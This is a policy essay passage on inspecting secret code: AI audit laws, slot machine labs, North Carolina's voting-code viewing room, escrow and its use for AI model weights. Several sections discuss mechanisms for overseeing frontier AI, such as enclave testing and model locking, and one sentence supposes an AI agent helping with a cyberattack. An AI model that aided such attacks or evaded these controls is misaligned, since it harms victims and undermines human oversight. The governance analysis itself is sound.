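The United States has no federal equivalent, and the federal government has been trying to limit state rules. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard that would override state AI laws (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus?*). Depending on how Congress wrote it, such a law could abolish the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

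Congress could also strengthen these obligations. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to hire an "independent verification organisation" (IVO) twice a year to check their compliance and whether their safety framework is adequate. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, receive their results and refer problems to the Attorney General. An IVO could fault a weak framework even if the company had followed it.

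California has tried a gentler way to get companies to submit their systems to the same kind of organisation. An early version of SB 813, in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers would have had civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a later version that replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

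This would have offered developers a large reward for submitting their systems but not required them to. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised an early version for managing risk without heavy regulation, but warned against settling too soon what the rules should be and who should certify compliance. The weakness of offering protection from lawsuits as the reward is that companies would prefer lenient certifiers, and the people who would lose their claims have no say in which certifier a company picks.

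The governor signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed an accepted standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone selling audits of AI controls needed for compliance with state law to join a public register from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

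When the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed AB 1405, they wrote that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked both standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The Assembly committee thought this was a likely reason California's earlier audit requirements had failed, and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how. If that is right, registering auditors first removes an objection to mandatory audits later. Virginia has been more cautious, ordering a study of whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible, according to PolicyRisk.

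Supporters also liked the division of labour in SB 813. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, argued that the state could choose the outcomes it wanted while accredited experts checked whether AI systems achieved them. The Chamber objected to a version that had a seven-member commission set the standards, arguing that seven people could not know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It also worried that voluntary standards might become requirements in practice. The legislature dropped the commission, but the worry about voluntary standards has some basis even under the final law, because a company that declines an audit may have to explain that choice to a jury.

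Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a system much closer to Nevada's. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly committee, he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fails high safety standards. Qualified third parties would test for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. This would give examiners the backing that the Illinois law lacks. It would also require a standard precise enough to justify keeping a product off the market, and no such standard exists yet for AI.

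### Whether a developer would leave

A common objection to strong inspection powers is that an AI company could stop serving a jurisdiction rather than hand over its weights, as the voting machine maker Diebold threatened to do in North Carolina over source code. The credibility of such a threat depends on the size of the market and the danger of a leak.

A developer must choose between leaving a market and accepting the added risk of a leak from handing its model's weights to an examiner. Looking only at these two losses, it should leave if the added probability of a leak, multiplied by the share of the company's value a leak would destroy, is greater than the share the market provides. If a leak would destroy half the company's value and the market provides 10 percent of it, the developer should leave only if the added risk exceeds 20 percent. For a market that provides 1 percent, the threshold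 would be 2 percent. California or the EU could therefore demand far more than a small state could. Any of them could also make staying more attractive by examining the model on the company's own computers, which would reduce the added risk.

The calculation leaves out the precedent a developer sets by giving its weights to one government. Twenty others may soon demand the same, some with poor security or hostile intentions, and the developer might leave a valuable market to discourage them. A leak would also probably hurt an AI developer more than a slot machine manufacturer. Nevada's licensing system makes a slot game's code less valuable to a thief, who would still need a licence and an approval to sell a copy there. A thief could run stolen model weights anywhere with enough computers.

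In the few real cases, one company made changes to return to a market and another kept its products out. When Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT's use of Italians' personal data in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there, then restored it about a month later after adding privacy information and age checks. Meta withheld new image-reading Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty, but it gave those models away free, so withholding them probably cost it little revenue. Neither dispute was about handing over secret weights.

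Companies seem unlikely to leave a state to avoid milder duties. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to keep operating in California, New York and Illinois, which would make those states' rules a national standard in practice. OpenAI has endorsed that outcome and calls it "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. These laws require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, an auditor who works under the company's security rules. Companies' acceptance of these laws is weak evidence of how they would respond to a demand for a copy of the weights.

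A government can also make leaving harder by regulating development as well as sales. The Illinois law defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, wherever the customers are. If the state where a company has its offices and data centres imposed a similar rule, the company could not avoid it by turning away local users. It would have to move its staff and computers, and few places have enough of either available.

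## The terms on which reviewers see secret code

A company that has to show its code to outsiders will still want to control how they see it. Confidential access lets outsiders examine secret material under terms meant to keep it secret. The terms set who may look, where, with what tools, for how long, and what they may say afterwards. Tightening a term makes a leak less likely but usually weakens the examination.

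Slot machine manufacturers mostly give everything to a laboratory. North Carolina lets counties and political parties send people to read voting machine code in a guarded room, while VotingWorks puts its code online.

| Term | Handover to a laboratory | North Carolina's viewing room | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Laboratory staff | Up to three people from each body with a right to look, after background checks | Anyone |
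| Where | The laboratory | A secure room that the state chooses | Anywhere |
| Tools | Any, including running the program | Only the analysis tools already on the vendor's computers | Any |
| Time | As long as testing takes | Ten business days | Unlimited |
| Speech afterwards | Full findings go to the manufacturer and the government | Flaws stay among the vendor, officials, courts and other authorised reviewers | Unrestricted |

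### Handing everything over

When a manufacturer submits a new slot machine to Gaming Laboratories International (GLI), it must send the source code, the payback calculations and two identical sets of every program in the machine, including the software for the printer and the banknote reader. It must also send the compiler and any other tools GLI needs to build the game. If those tools don't run on an ordinary PC, the manufacturer has to supply the computers as well. Each part of the source code must carry a history of who changed it, when and why.

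Some of the items help testers navigate the compiled program. A link map shows where each piece of the program ended up, and a symbol table matches those locations to the names the programmers used. GLI also asks where the machine keeps its critical data, and how and when it checks that data. The manufacturer must also provide a way to copy a machine's memory onto another circuit board and recreate the last state of the game. An investigator could use this in a jackpot dispute between a player and a casino to see what the machine was doing at the time.

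New Jersey has its own state laboratory, which asks manufacturers for much the same material. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Information Required for New Gaming Device Approval* (2005) lists all source code, all compiled code, circuit diagrams, a prototype, and the compiler or access to it. When a manufacturer asks to change approved software, its chief developer must sign, in blue ink, that the supporting documents are accurate and complete. Under a more recent rule, the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Submission requirements*, the state does not treat a product as submitted until everything needed for testing has arrived, so a manufacturer that holds something back only delays its own approval.

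With all this material, testers can build, run and alter the game, and try to break it. A thief could do the same, and a laboratory that serves a whole industry holds the secrets of many competitors.

The rules for protecting those secrets mostly cover laboratories' staff and records. The EAC forbids voting system laboratories to use anyone in testing who has been convicted of a felony or any crime of fraud or deception. Laboratories must keep test records in "a safe and secure environment" for at least five years after the last test of a system, and tell the EAC within 15 days if they change owners. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, also requires legally enforceable commitments to confidentiality. Laboratories restrict the use of their own documents as well. When Diebold hired the laboratory CIBER to review some of its code, CIBER's *Diebold Code Review* (2006),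 now on a Texas government website, carried a notice limiting it to the intended recipient and forbidding any other use without written approval.

An AI developer that handed over its weights on these terms would need the laboratory's security to be as good as its own. That standard would be hard for most outside evaluators to meet, because they are far smaller than the companies they test.

### North Carolina's viewing room

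In North Carolina, the State Board of Elections or an independent expert must review a voting system's source code before the Board certifies it. State law also lets the county buying the system, the state's Department of Information Technology and the state chair of each recognised political party review the code. Each may send up to three people, but not a business competitor of the vendor, according to the statute reproduced in the Rules Review Commission's *RRC Staff Opinion* (2022). They examine a copy that the vendor has placed in escrow (see the next section). *Authorized Access to Voting System Information in Escrow* (08 NCAC 04 .0308), a State Board rule that took effect on 1 February 2024, sets out the detailed terms.

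A party must make its request at least 90 days before early voting begins. Each reviewer must be a US citizen, give the Board a résumé and go through a criminal record check. Any felony conviction disqualifies a reviewer, as does a lesser conviction involving theft, deception or unlawful access to information. The reviewer must also swear that they have never leaked confidential information, lost a security clearance for cause, or faced a legal claim over trade secrets, a confidentiality agreement, copyright or patents. The only exception is a claim that a court dismissed permanently and without a settlement. The Board then has 30 days to issue a written authorisation.

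These checks protect the vendor from rivals and from people with a record of leaking. But the condition about legal claims could also exclude some of the best reviewers, and a vendor could in principle use it to disqualify a critic by suing. Manufacturers sometimes threaten or sue security researchers who find flaws in their products, and a researcher who settled such a case to avoid the cost of a trial could not take part.

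The résumé is a weaker check than it seems, because the rule sets no minimum qualifications. *Request for Changes Pursuant to G.S. 150B-21.10* (Cox and Peaslee, 2024) records an exchange about this between the Board and the Rules Review Commission, the state body that checks new regulations. The Board wanted to know reviewers' backgrounds partly to interpret any flaw they reported.

The Board chooses the room, and the vendor supplies up to three computers loaded with the code and some analysis tools. The computers may not connect to any network, and once they are loaded, tamper-evident seals cover the ports so nobody can plug in a memory stick. Each reviewer has a separate login, and the screens lock after at most ten minutes. Reviewers agree to searches like those at the state legislature's office buildings, and they may not bring in a phone, camera, smartwatch or any other electronic device.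 State staff record who enters and what they carry, and inspect the computers before and after the review.

All this makes it hard to leave with a copy. It also means that a reviewer can't look up whether a component has a known flaw, or send a puzzling passage to a colleague who knows the programming language better. Reviewers also depend on the vendor to load the same code that is in escrow and, for the most part, the same code that runs in polling places. (A later section covers how to check that.)

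An earlier draft would have had the vendor and the Board approve the analysis tools in advance. The commission's lawyer asked what process and criteria they would use, and the Board removed the provision rather than answer. The final rule limits reviewers to the tools already on the computers, which must include those "necessary" for viewing, searching and analysing the code. If a vendor loaded poor tools, the reviewer could complain to the Board, but the vendor would have 14 days to respond, which is as long as the whole review.

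The most serious restriction is that reviewers may read the software but not run it. In an earlier round of questions, Peaslee (2022) asked in *Request for Changes Pursuant to G.S. 150B-21.10* what reviewers would be reviewing if they weren't testing software components. The Board eventually answered, citing dictionary definitions, that the "review and examination" allowed by state law means looking at something carefully and does not include testing it.

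Reading alone can reveal a good deal, such as a password written into the code or a missing check on a vote total. But a reviewer who suspects that a damaged ballot file would crash the scanner cannot feed it one and find out. The vendor can reply that some other part of the system prevents the problem, and the reviewer has no way to settle the argument. Faults that appear only when the software meets real paper and real sensors are out of reach entirely. Applied to an AI model, the same restriction would leave very little to examine, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads code. (The section on model weights covers secure ways to let auditors run a model.)

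The review may last ten business days, during office hours, and may not take place between the start of early voting and the end of the official count. This avoids disrupting election staff at their busiest time. Three people working eight hours a day would have 240 hours. At 200 lines an hour, a fairly quick pace for careful reading, they could read 48,000 lines, while a voting system may have several hundred thousand. Sensible reviewers would start with the riskiest parts and use the automated tools to search the rest, but anyone hiding something would try to put it where a hurried reader wouldn't look.

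Up to three of the vendor's employees may watch the entire review but may not interfere, and reviewers must give the Board copies of their notes. This supervision should deter copying, but it also lets the vendor see which files interest the reviewers and probably makes it hard to speak frankly in the room.

Afterwards, reviewers may not tell the public about any "perceived flaw or vulnerability". They may tell the vendor, the State Board, other authorised reviewers, and certain staff at the EAC and the federal cybersecurity agency. The Board added courts to the list, with filings under seal, after the commission's lawyer asked whether a reviewer who found a flaw could sue. Keeping a flaw quiet gives the vendor time to fix it before attackers find out. Security researchers often give companies a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they publish. North Carolina's restriction has no end date,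 so it puts less pressure on the vendor to act. It also seems to let reviewers announce that they found no flaws but not that they found some, which would make any public statement about a review hard to interpret.

No review under the rule appears to have become public. A party could have held one quietly, since its chair can appoint reviewers in writing, but a county or the State Board must choose its reviewers by a vote in a public meeting. It would not be surprising if nobody had used the rule, since a party would have to find and pay qualified people and could not tell voters about any problem they found.

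### Publishing the code

Anyone can download VotingWorks' code, study it with any tools they like and publish what they find. Outsiders can also suggest changes, but only VotingWorks can make them, and the EAC must review or approve a changed version before customers use it, according to Votebeat's *Can VotingWorks’ publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (2025). The company ran its first pilot in Mississippi in 2019. By early 2025 it had contracts with five counties there and with at least 40 towns and two cities in New Hampshire. New Hampshire's approval of the system depended on federal certification by the end of 2026.

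VotingWorks met that deadline with about three months to spare. SLI tested VxSuite 4.0 from December 2024 to June 2026 (Bickley, *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report*, 2026). The laboratory revised its report twice in response to the EAC's comments, and the agency accepted the third version on 27 August (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report*, 2026). VotingWorks announced the certification on 28 September, and the EAC now lists the next version, VxSuite 4.1, among the systems under test. Even though VotingWorks published its code, SLI still reviewed the source code of every application, and the testing took about 18 months, compared with 11 for Hart's Verity Vanguard.

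Other manufacturers keep their code private because they worry about revealing vulnerabilities. VotingWorks' founder, Ben Adida, argues that disclosure is safer because outsiders can point out flaws and the company can fix them. *Election integrity requires free software* (Kooyman, 2026) makes a similar case on behalf of the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that anyone may study and change. Kooyman argues that outsiders could test the code and recommend improvements long before a problem affects an election.

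Publishing source code helps uncover flaws only if capable people read it. OpenSSL, a public encryption library that much of the web relied on, contained the serious flaw known as Heartbleed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. If someone publishes a flaw in a voting machine a month before an election, attackers can read about it immediately, while the corrected version still needs EAC approval. Secrecy doesn't remove the flaw, though, and an attacker may find it without the source code.

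Publication can also persuade people whom a confidential review could hardly persuade, since nobody may discuss its findings. Rodney Phillips, the town moderator in Loudon, New Hampshire, and a retired software engineer, told Votebeat that the public code "won over some detractors" of voting machines, though this is evidence from only one town.

### What test reports leave out

The EAC's policy is to publish any document it receives in the certification programme unless the law protects it. Laboratories must write their reports for non-technical readers as far as possible. They must leave out proprietary test cases, and can include trade secrets only when really needed. The public can therefore learn which versions SLI tested, which requirements it covered and how many test cases it used, but not exactly what it did.

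The VotingWorks report withholds nearly as much as the others, even though the code is public. SLI marked its source code review results, its table of test cases and its test suites as proprietary. Anyone can read the code and SLI's conclusion that it met all the source code requirements, but not what the reviewers criticised before VotingWorks corrected it. Since the code is public, the restriction presumably protects the laboratory's methods. The EAC does see the test cases and the evidence from them before it approves a report.

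Gambling reports are mostly private. The laboratory sends them to the manufacturer and the regulators, and players have no practical way to find out how thoroughly anyone examined a game. Publishing a full report could help a competitor or a cheat, but a summary like the EAC's would carry much less risk and would at least show players which version the laboratory examined and against which standard.

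Even the laboratory doesn't read all the code in a voting machine. *Testing Requirements*, part of a draft successor to the 2005 voting guidelines, sorted software by how closely it had to be examined. For the core logic, which records and counts votes, someone had to show that the program was correct. The rest of the voting application had to meet coding standards. An off-the-shelf product, such as an ordinary operating system, needed only black-box testing, with no source code review.

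The exemption is practical because a voting machine company usually has no right to hand over Microsoft's source code, and reading an entire operating system would take far longer than testing the voting software. Use by many people for many purposes also tests a product far more than one laboratory could. The draft counted a product as off-the-shelf only if it had "many different applications", which stopped manufacturers from using the label for vote-counting code. VotingWorks' system includes the Chromium web browser and software from Debian, a version of the Linux operating system. Their code is public too, but SLI didn't have to review it if it was unmodified, just as with Windows in Hart's system.

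The weakness is that popular software also has flaws, and attackers study it more than they study any voting machine. An unmodified copy has the same flaws as the original.

### Ron Harris

Ronald Harris worked for years as a technician in the electronic division of Nevada's Gaming Control Board. State agents used laptops to check that casino slot machines were working properly. Harris secretly wrote a program for those laptops, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. When an agent connected a laptop to inspect a machine, the program installed code that would produce a jackpot after a particular sequence of coin bets. Harris's companions then played the machines and collected the jackpots.

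By late 1994 Harris had a method that required no tampering. Anyone who knows how a software RNG works and can determine its current position can calculate the numbers that come next. Harris wrote a program that predicted winning plays in video poker and keno, a game in which players bet on the numbers a machine will draw. In December he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in less than five minutes.

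They then went to Atlantic City, where McNeal hit a $100,000 keno jackpot at Bally's Park Place. Police arrested him at the casino before it paid him, and arrested Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Exclusion List* records the allegation that they used proprietary software information to try to obtain the jackpot illegally. The Control Board fired Harris within days of his arrest on 15 January 1995, and Nevada arrested him again that December over the slot machines, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology*.

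Harris pleaded guilty to four counts of cheating in August 1996, and a judge later sentenced him to seven years in prison. Prosecutors identified at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots from the tax forms of Harris and three companions, but said nobody knew the real total. His lawyer said Harris had made only $15,000. Two women who had collected jackpots said they had not known about the scheme, and received probation after pleading to lesser charges. Nevada also put Harris in its "black book" of people barred from casinos, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheat accomplice enters guilty plea*. In taped interviews, Harris accused senior Board officials of granting licences under political pressure. The attorney general's office found no evidence for this, and someone leaked the confidential tapes to ABC News.

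Only some of North Carolina's restrictions would have helped against Harris. A criminal record check can't stop a first offence. Read-only access would have blocked the slot machine scheme, which depended on putting new code into the machines. A second person reviewing the inspection software might also have caught it. The keno scheme was harder to prevent because Harris needed only to understand the game. A sealed room makes it difficult to take away a copy of a million lines of code, but a good programmer could remember how a short random number generator works.

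### Where other leaks came from

Harris worked for the state, and confirmed leaks from private laboratories are hard to find. In the closest case, in October 2006, someone anonymously sent three disks of Diebold code to Cheryl Kagan, a former Maryland legislator who had criticised the state's voting machines. One disk held an old version of the touchscreen software and the other two held old election management software, according to The Washington Times (2006).

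The disks carried the logos of two laboratories, Ciber and Wyle, which sent such disks to Maryland's election board after testing. Ciber said the disks had not come from it, and Wyle said it wasn't missing any, according to a *Washington Post* report archived by the Information Security News mailing list. An unsigned note with the disks claimed that someone had accidentally picked them up at the election board's offices, but the board said they did not belong to it, according to a news story republished by CorpWatch. The logos alone don't show who lost the disks, because if the note was true, the board lost them and the laboratories did nothing wrong.

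Other cases have clearer origins. G5 Cyber Security's *Diebold Voting Machine Source Code Leaked Again* reports that a critic of Diebold found similar code through a Google search in 2003. The files were on one of Diebold's servers, so the leak was the vendor's mistake. The Las Vegas Sun's *Software flaw could have allowed man to cheat* describes a programmer who exploited a flaw he had created in GameTech's electronic bingo software to play more games than he had paid for. Nevada temporarily withdrew more than 3,000 handheld units to check them. In 2021 a county clerk in Mesa County, Colorado, let an outsider copy software from the county's Dominion election equipment, and copies later appeared online.

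The lack of a confirmed laboratory leak is only mildly reassuring, because a laboratory might never notice that someone had copied a disk and would have little reason to announce it if it did. After the Maryland incident, the computer scientist Edward Felten said of the Diebold code, "It's hard to keep a secret like this for a long time", in a news report that VotersUnite reposted.

A manufacturer can prepare for a leak by making its code less useful to whoever obtains it. GLI describes a random number generator that takes its starting value from a hardware device, so someone who read all of its code would still not know that value. A voting system can similarly rely on secret encryption keys and on paper ballots that officials can recount. AI developers have no equivalent for their weights, because a thief who copies the weights has the model.

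## Source code escrow

North Carolina's reviewers read a copy of the code that the vendor has placed in escrow, meaning a third party holds it and may open it only under conditions set beforehand. The vendor is the depositor, the third party is the agent, and whoever may receive or see the material is the beneficiary. A contract or law specifies what the vendor must deposit and which events, called release conditions, give the beneficiary access. In commercial contracts, these are typically bankruptcy, a breach of the agreement or a failure to provide support, according to NCC Group's *What's in Your Software Escrow Deposit?* (2021).

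Most commercial escrow is for continuity. If a scanner manufacturer goes bankrupt, a county with only the compiled program can't easily fix a fault, but with the source code it could hire someone else to do so. Escrow for inspection lets an authority examine the code while the vendor is still in business. Escrow for evidence preserves a reference copy so someone can later compare it with the program in a machine or find out what an old version did.

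These purposes require different deposits. A customer worried about continuity wants the latest version and everything needed to maintain it. An investigator wants the exact version in use on a particular day, even if it was faulty. An agent who keeps only the newest deposit therefore meets the customer's needs but discards versions an investigator may need.

### Checking the deposit

A deposit can be useless without anyone noticing, because people rarely open it until something has gone wrong. Agents therefore offer to check it. Escode's *Best software escrow provider*, from the NCC Group business that does this work, lists checks of completeness, the build, deployment and technical readiness. The checks range from very easy to fairly demanding:

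| Check | What the agent does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Confirms that the files came and that they open | Half the program is missing |
| Completeness | Compares the files with a list of what the product needs | The list is wrong, or the code doesn't compile |
| Build | Compiles the code using the vendor's instructions | The result isn't the version that customers use |
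| Working copy | Installs the result and compares it with the live product | The vendor changes the product the next day and doesn't update the deposit |

Suppose a scanner's code needs an old compiler that nobody sells any more, and the vendor forgot to list it. The vendor's engineers might not notice, because they have had it on their computers for years. The deposit would pass the first two checks, but an agent who tried to build the program on a clean computer would discover the problem.

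### North Carolina's escrow law

North Carolina uses escrow for both continuity and inspection. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems*, a vendor with a contract to provide a voting system must deposit all software relevant to how the system works with an escrow agent approved by the State Board of Elections. The deposit includes source code, compiled code, build scripts, compiling instructions, design documents and a list of the programmers who created the software.

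The statute relies on oaths rather than requiring the agent to build the software. The vendor must swear that the source code is complete. Its chief executive must swear that the deposited material matches what the state's machines use, and must ensure that it continues to match. Wilfully breaking these duties is a felony, and so is putting new source code into a working system without telling the Board. The Board can also impose a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. The oath gives the chief executive a strong reason to ask questions, but he or she can still swear honestly to something an employee got wrong.

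A companion statute, the North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems* (2015), sets the conditions for release. The escrow agent must give the source code to the county that bought the system if the vendor goes bankrupt or fails to repair or update the software as agreed. The county may then use the code for the rest of its contract. People entitled to inspect the code can do so without waiting for either event, but they must accept the viewing room's conditions.

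### Diebold's withdrawal

The legislature passed the law in August 2005. In the previous year's election, voting machines had accepted more ballots than they could store, and the state had lost more than 4,000 votes. Diebold, which had machines in about 20 counties, said it could not comply because its system contained other companies' software, including Windows, that it had no right to deposit. It also said it couldn't list all the programmers.

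Diebold sued the State Board of Elections on 4 November 2005. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the company obtained a temporary order that let it bid for the state's business without risking liability. The EFF, a digital rights group, joined the case on behalf of Joyce McCloy, a local campaigner. On 28 November the judge dismissed Diebold's complaint. The court found no dispute about what the law said or how to interpret it, according to Hall (2006) in *State legislation and regulation*.

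Three days later the Board certified Diebold anyway, along with ES&S and, conditionally, Sequoia. *North Carolina Certifies Voting Machine Vendors* (Carlson, 2005) reported that vendors would not have to deposit third-party code, but would have to tell the Board where companies such as Microsoft had placed their own code in escrow. This alone would not have given the Board the right to read that code.

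EFF sued the Board on 8 December. It argued that the Board had to review all the source code before certifying a system, but had certified three vendors without obtaining theirs. The Board replied that third-party software was exempt. After a hearing on 14 December, the judge asked for further arguments, according to *Legal Actions*, a chronology of the dispute, and then denied EFF's motion. Diebold still had to deposit its code by 22 December, and it withdrew from the bidding that day, according to EFF.

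Some press accounts date Diebold's departure about three weeks earlier. Engadget's *Embattled Diebold withdraws from North Carolina* (2005) is dated 30 November, and Techdirt's *Diebold Says So Long To North Carolina* also treated the departure as settled after the judge's first ruling. At that point Diebold had only threatened to leave, as Slashdot's *Diebold Threatens to Pull Out of North Carolina* correctly reported. EFF was a party to the dispute and not neutral, but its account of the later withdrawal is specific and quotes Diebold's letter to the Board, which offered to help "revise" the law so that all vendors could comply.

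Diebold's explanation is only partly convincing. Its spokesman said the state had determined that no vendor could comply, according to Computerwoche's *EFF files suit over e-voting in N.C*. But ES&S said it would meet the escrow requirements, and ES&S took over the market. Perhaps Diebold was less willing to rely on the Board's workaround, which was not in the statute and might not have protected it from prosecution. Diebold's critics suspected it was afraid of what reviewers would find. The state could have removed Diebold's best argument by requiring vendors to deposit all the code they had written themselves and identify the exact version of everything else.

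### Opening a deposit in Wisconsin

In Wisconsin, vendors deposit their vote-counting code with the state's elections commission, and in a recount each party has the right to have people examine it. The commission must also verify that the deposited code corresponds to the instructions the machines use, according to the Wisconsin Legislature.

Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, invoked this right in December 2016. The Wisconsin Elections Commission ruled on the terms of access in its March 2018 decision, *Jill Stein Campaign Request for Access to Software Components*. Her campaign wanted 145 person-weeks for experts to look for security flaws and test whether they could exploit them. The manufacturers wanted the campaign to run test ballots through the machines without seeing any source code. The commission allowed 12 people three weeks to read the code, search it with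 automated tools and run test ballots, but did not let them try out attacks. It reasoned that the law was about whether the machines had counted accurately, and that hypothetical security flaws were irrelevant to that.

A manufacturer then argued in court that the reviewers should have to keep their opinions secret. It lost because the law protects the code but not opinions about it, according to Hamilton Consulting. The recount had taken 12 days, but the litigation over the reviewers' rights lasted until September 2020, according to Green Pages, a Green Party newspaper. By then, the winner's term was nearly over. Unlike these reviewers, North Carolina's may not tell the public about flaws.

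### The EAC's repository

The EAC uses escrow mainly for evidence. Before the EAC certifies a voting system, the laboratory must place the trusted build (described in the next section) in the agency's repository, according to the EAC's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual, Version 3.0*. The deposit includes the source code, the compiled program, their hashes and the compiler settings. It also includes either the storage from the computer that made the build or a virtual machine, which is a software copy of that computer that can run on another one. Voting systems often have to work for more than a decade, so the build instructions must let someone repeat the build long after the original engineers have left.

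The manufacturer and the laboratory must confirm the deposit in a letter signed under penalty of law. The EAC also requires the laboratory to verify the trusted build and related materials at the end of testing. This is more reassuring than North Carolina's oath because the public doesn't have to rely only on the manufacturer's word that the deposit is complete.

The manufacturer must also provide a tool that lets election officials check, without reading the code, whether a machine still has its certified software. If they find a difference, they can compare the machine's software with the original in the repository. Since the EAC is both the agent and a beneficiary, it can use the deposit without waiting for a vendor to fail.

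### What an AI deposit would need

Some companies already sell escrow for AI models, mainly for continuity. Escode's *What is software escrow* describes a service that holds weights and the other materials needed to reconstruct a model. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* also lists earlier versions, training data, deployment settings and prompts. According to Codekeeper's *AI escrow*, the company copies the material daily and checks monthly that the agreed parts are there, and customers on a higher plan can have the system rebuilt. These are sellers' descriptions, so they are weak evidence that a customer could recover a working system. The service would make sense for a hospital that depends on a small company's specialised model. No frontier developer appears to have announced that it uses such a service.

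A model's weights aren't enough to run it. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) describes a speech recognition model whose main file contains the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts between text and the units the model processes. Even that file needs compatible software to run, and further files to resume training. A frontier model also needs serving code to run it across many chips. To test the same product the public used, an investigator would need the developer's hidden instructions, the model's tools and the filters that block some requests and answers as well.

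Running an escrowed model would be harder than storing it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. But running it would take at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, so the three computers in North Carolina's viewing room would not be enough.

Checking the deposit would also be harder. An agent can compile source code in hours, but the equivalent for an AI model is to repeat its training. For a frontier model, that is extremely expensive and would probably not produce identical weights. A cheaper check would be to send several thousand questions to both the deposited model and the live service and compare the answers. This should reveal an incomplete or badly outdated deposit, though it could miss a subtle change.

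### The risk of a second copy

Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 5 percent chance of stealing them from the escrow agent. If those risks are independent, the deposit more than triples the annual chance of at least one theft, from 2 percent to about 7 percent (1 − 0.98 × 0.95).

The AI research organisation MIRI (2024) gives Meta's LLaMA-1 and a model from the French company Mistral as examples of leaked weights. Both companies had given copies to outsiders. Meta had shared LLaMA-1 with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping weights in a small number of physical locations, partly because an overseer can't monitor how people use a model without knowing everywhere it runs.

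Theft would be less likely if one agent held the encrypted weights and another held the key, because a thief would have to steal from both. Again assuming independence, a 5 percent chance of theft from each agent means a 0.25 percent chance of theft from both. But the first agent could not tell whether its file contained a working model or random numbers, and if the second agent lost the key, the deposit would be worthless.

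*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a more ambitious version of escrow called model locking. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training. The developer could still test the model, but could not use it outside authorised environments until an oversight body granted a key. As with Nevada's licensing, the developer would need permission before release. Model locking would also require suitable chips and an extremely trustworthy keyholder.

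### What would open an AI deposit

A developer's bankruptcy is a poor reason to release a frontier model's weights to customers. The weights would probably be among the company's most valuable assets, so a buyer would have good reason to keep the service running, and many customers could switch to a competitor. Giving the weights to thousands of customers would effectively publish them, along with any dangerous abilities that the company's filters had been blocking.

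Inspection usually doesn't require a deposit either, as long as the developer still runs the model and cooperates. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. They put a model and test questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer, so that the institute could not copy the model and Anthropic could not read the questions. The test took less than two hours, but the model was GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards and already public.

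The strongest case for escrow is that it preserves evidence. Suppose an AI agent helps carry out a cyberattack in March, its developer withdraws the model in June, and the victim sues in September. The court would need the model as it was in March, including its instructions and filters. Johnson and Obradovich (2024), in *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history*, call for ways of retiring models that preserve them for research while respecting developers' interest in restricting access. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That is useful, but it leaves the company holding evidence that could be used against it.

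A court order or a formal investigation of a serious incident would be a sensible release condition, because everyone can tell whether either one has happened. The dispute in Wisconsin is a good reason to settle in advance who may test the model, with what tools, and what they may publish. The investigators could work at a secure site so that opening the deposit doesn't create another copy.

Developers might still worry that a government would find other uses for their weights. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* discusses the US Department of War's confrontation with Anthropic in early 2026 over military use of AI. It treats nationalisation largely as a question of who holds a model and who decides on its release. A government that already held the weights would need only the power to decide on their release.

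### Depositing only a hash

A developer could instead deposit a hash of the weights, which would be worthless to a thief. If a court later asked for the March version, the developer would have to produce a file that matched the hash. But nobody can recover a model from its hash, so the deposit wouldn't let anyone inspect the model or keep using it without the developer. The hash is useful as evidence only if the developer still has the file and hands it over. The archive for *ReplayAudit* (2026), a study of how to audit AI training, has a similar limitation. It lists 172 large files by location and hash but doesn't include them, and rerunning the main audits requires the missing data.

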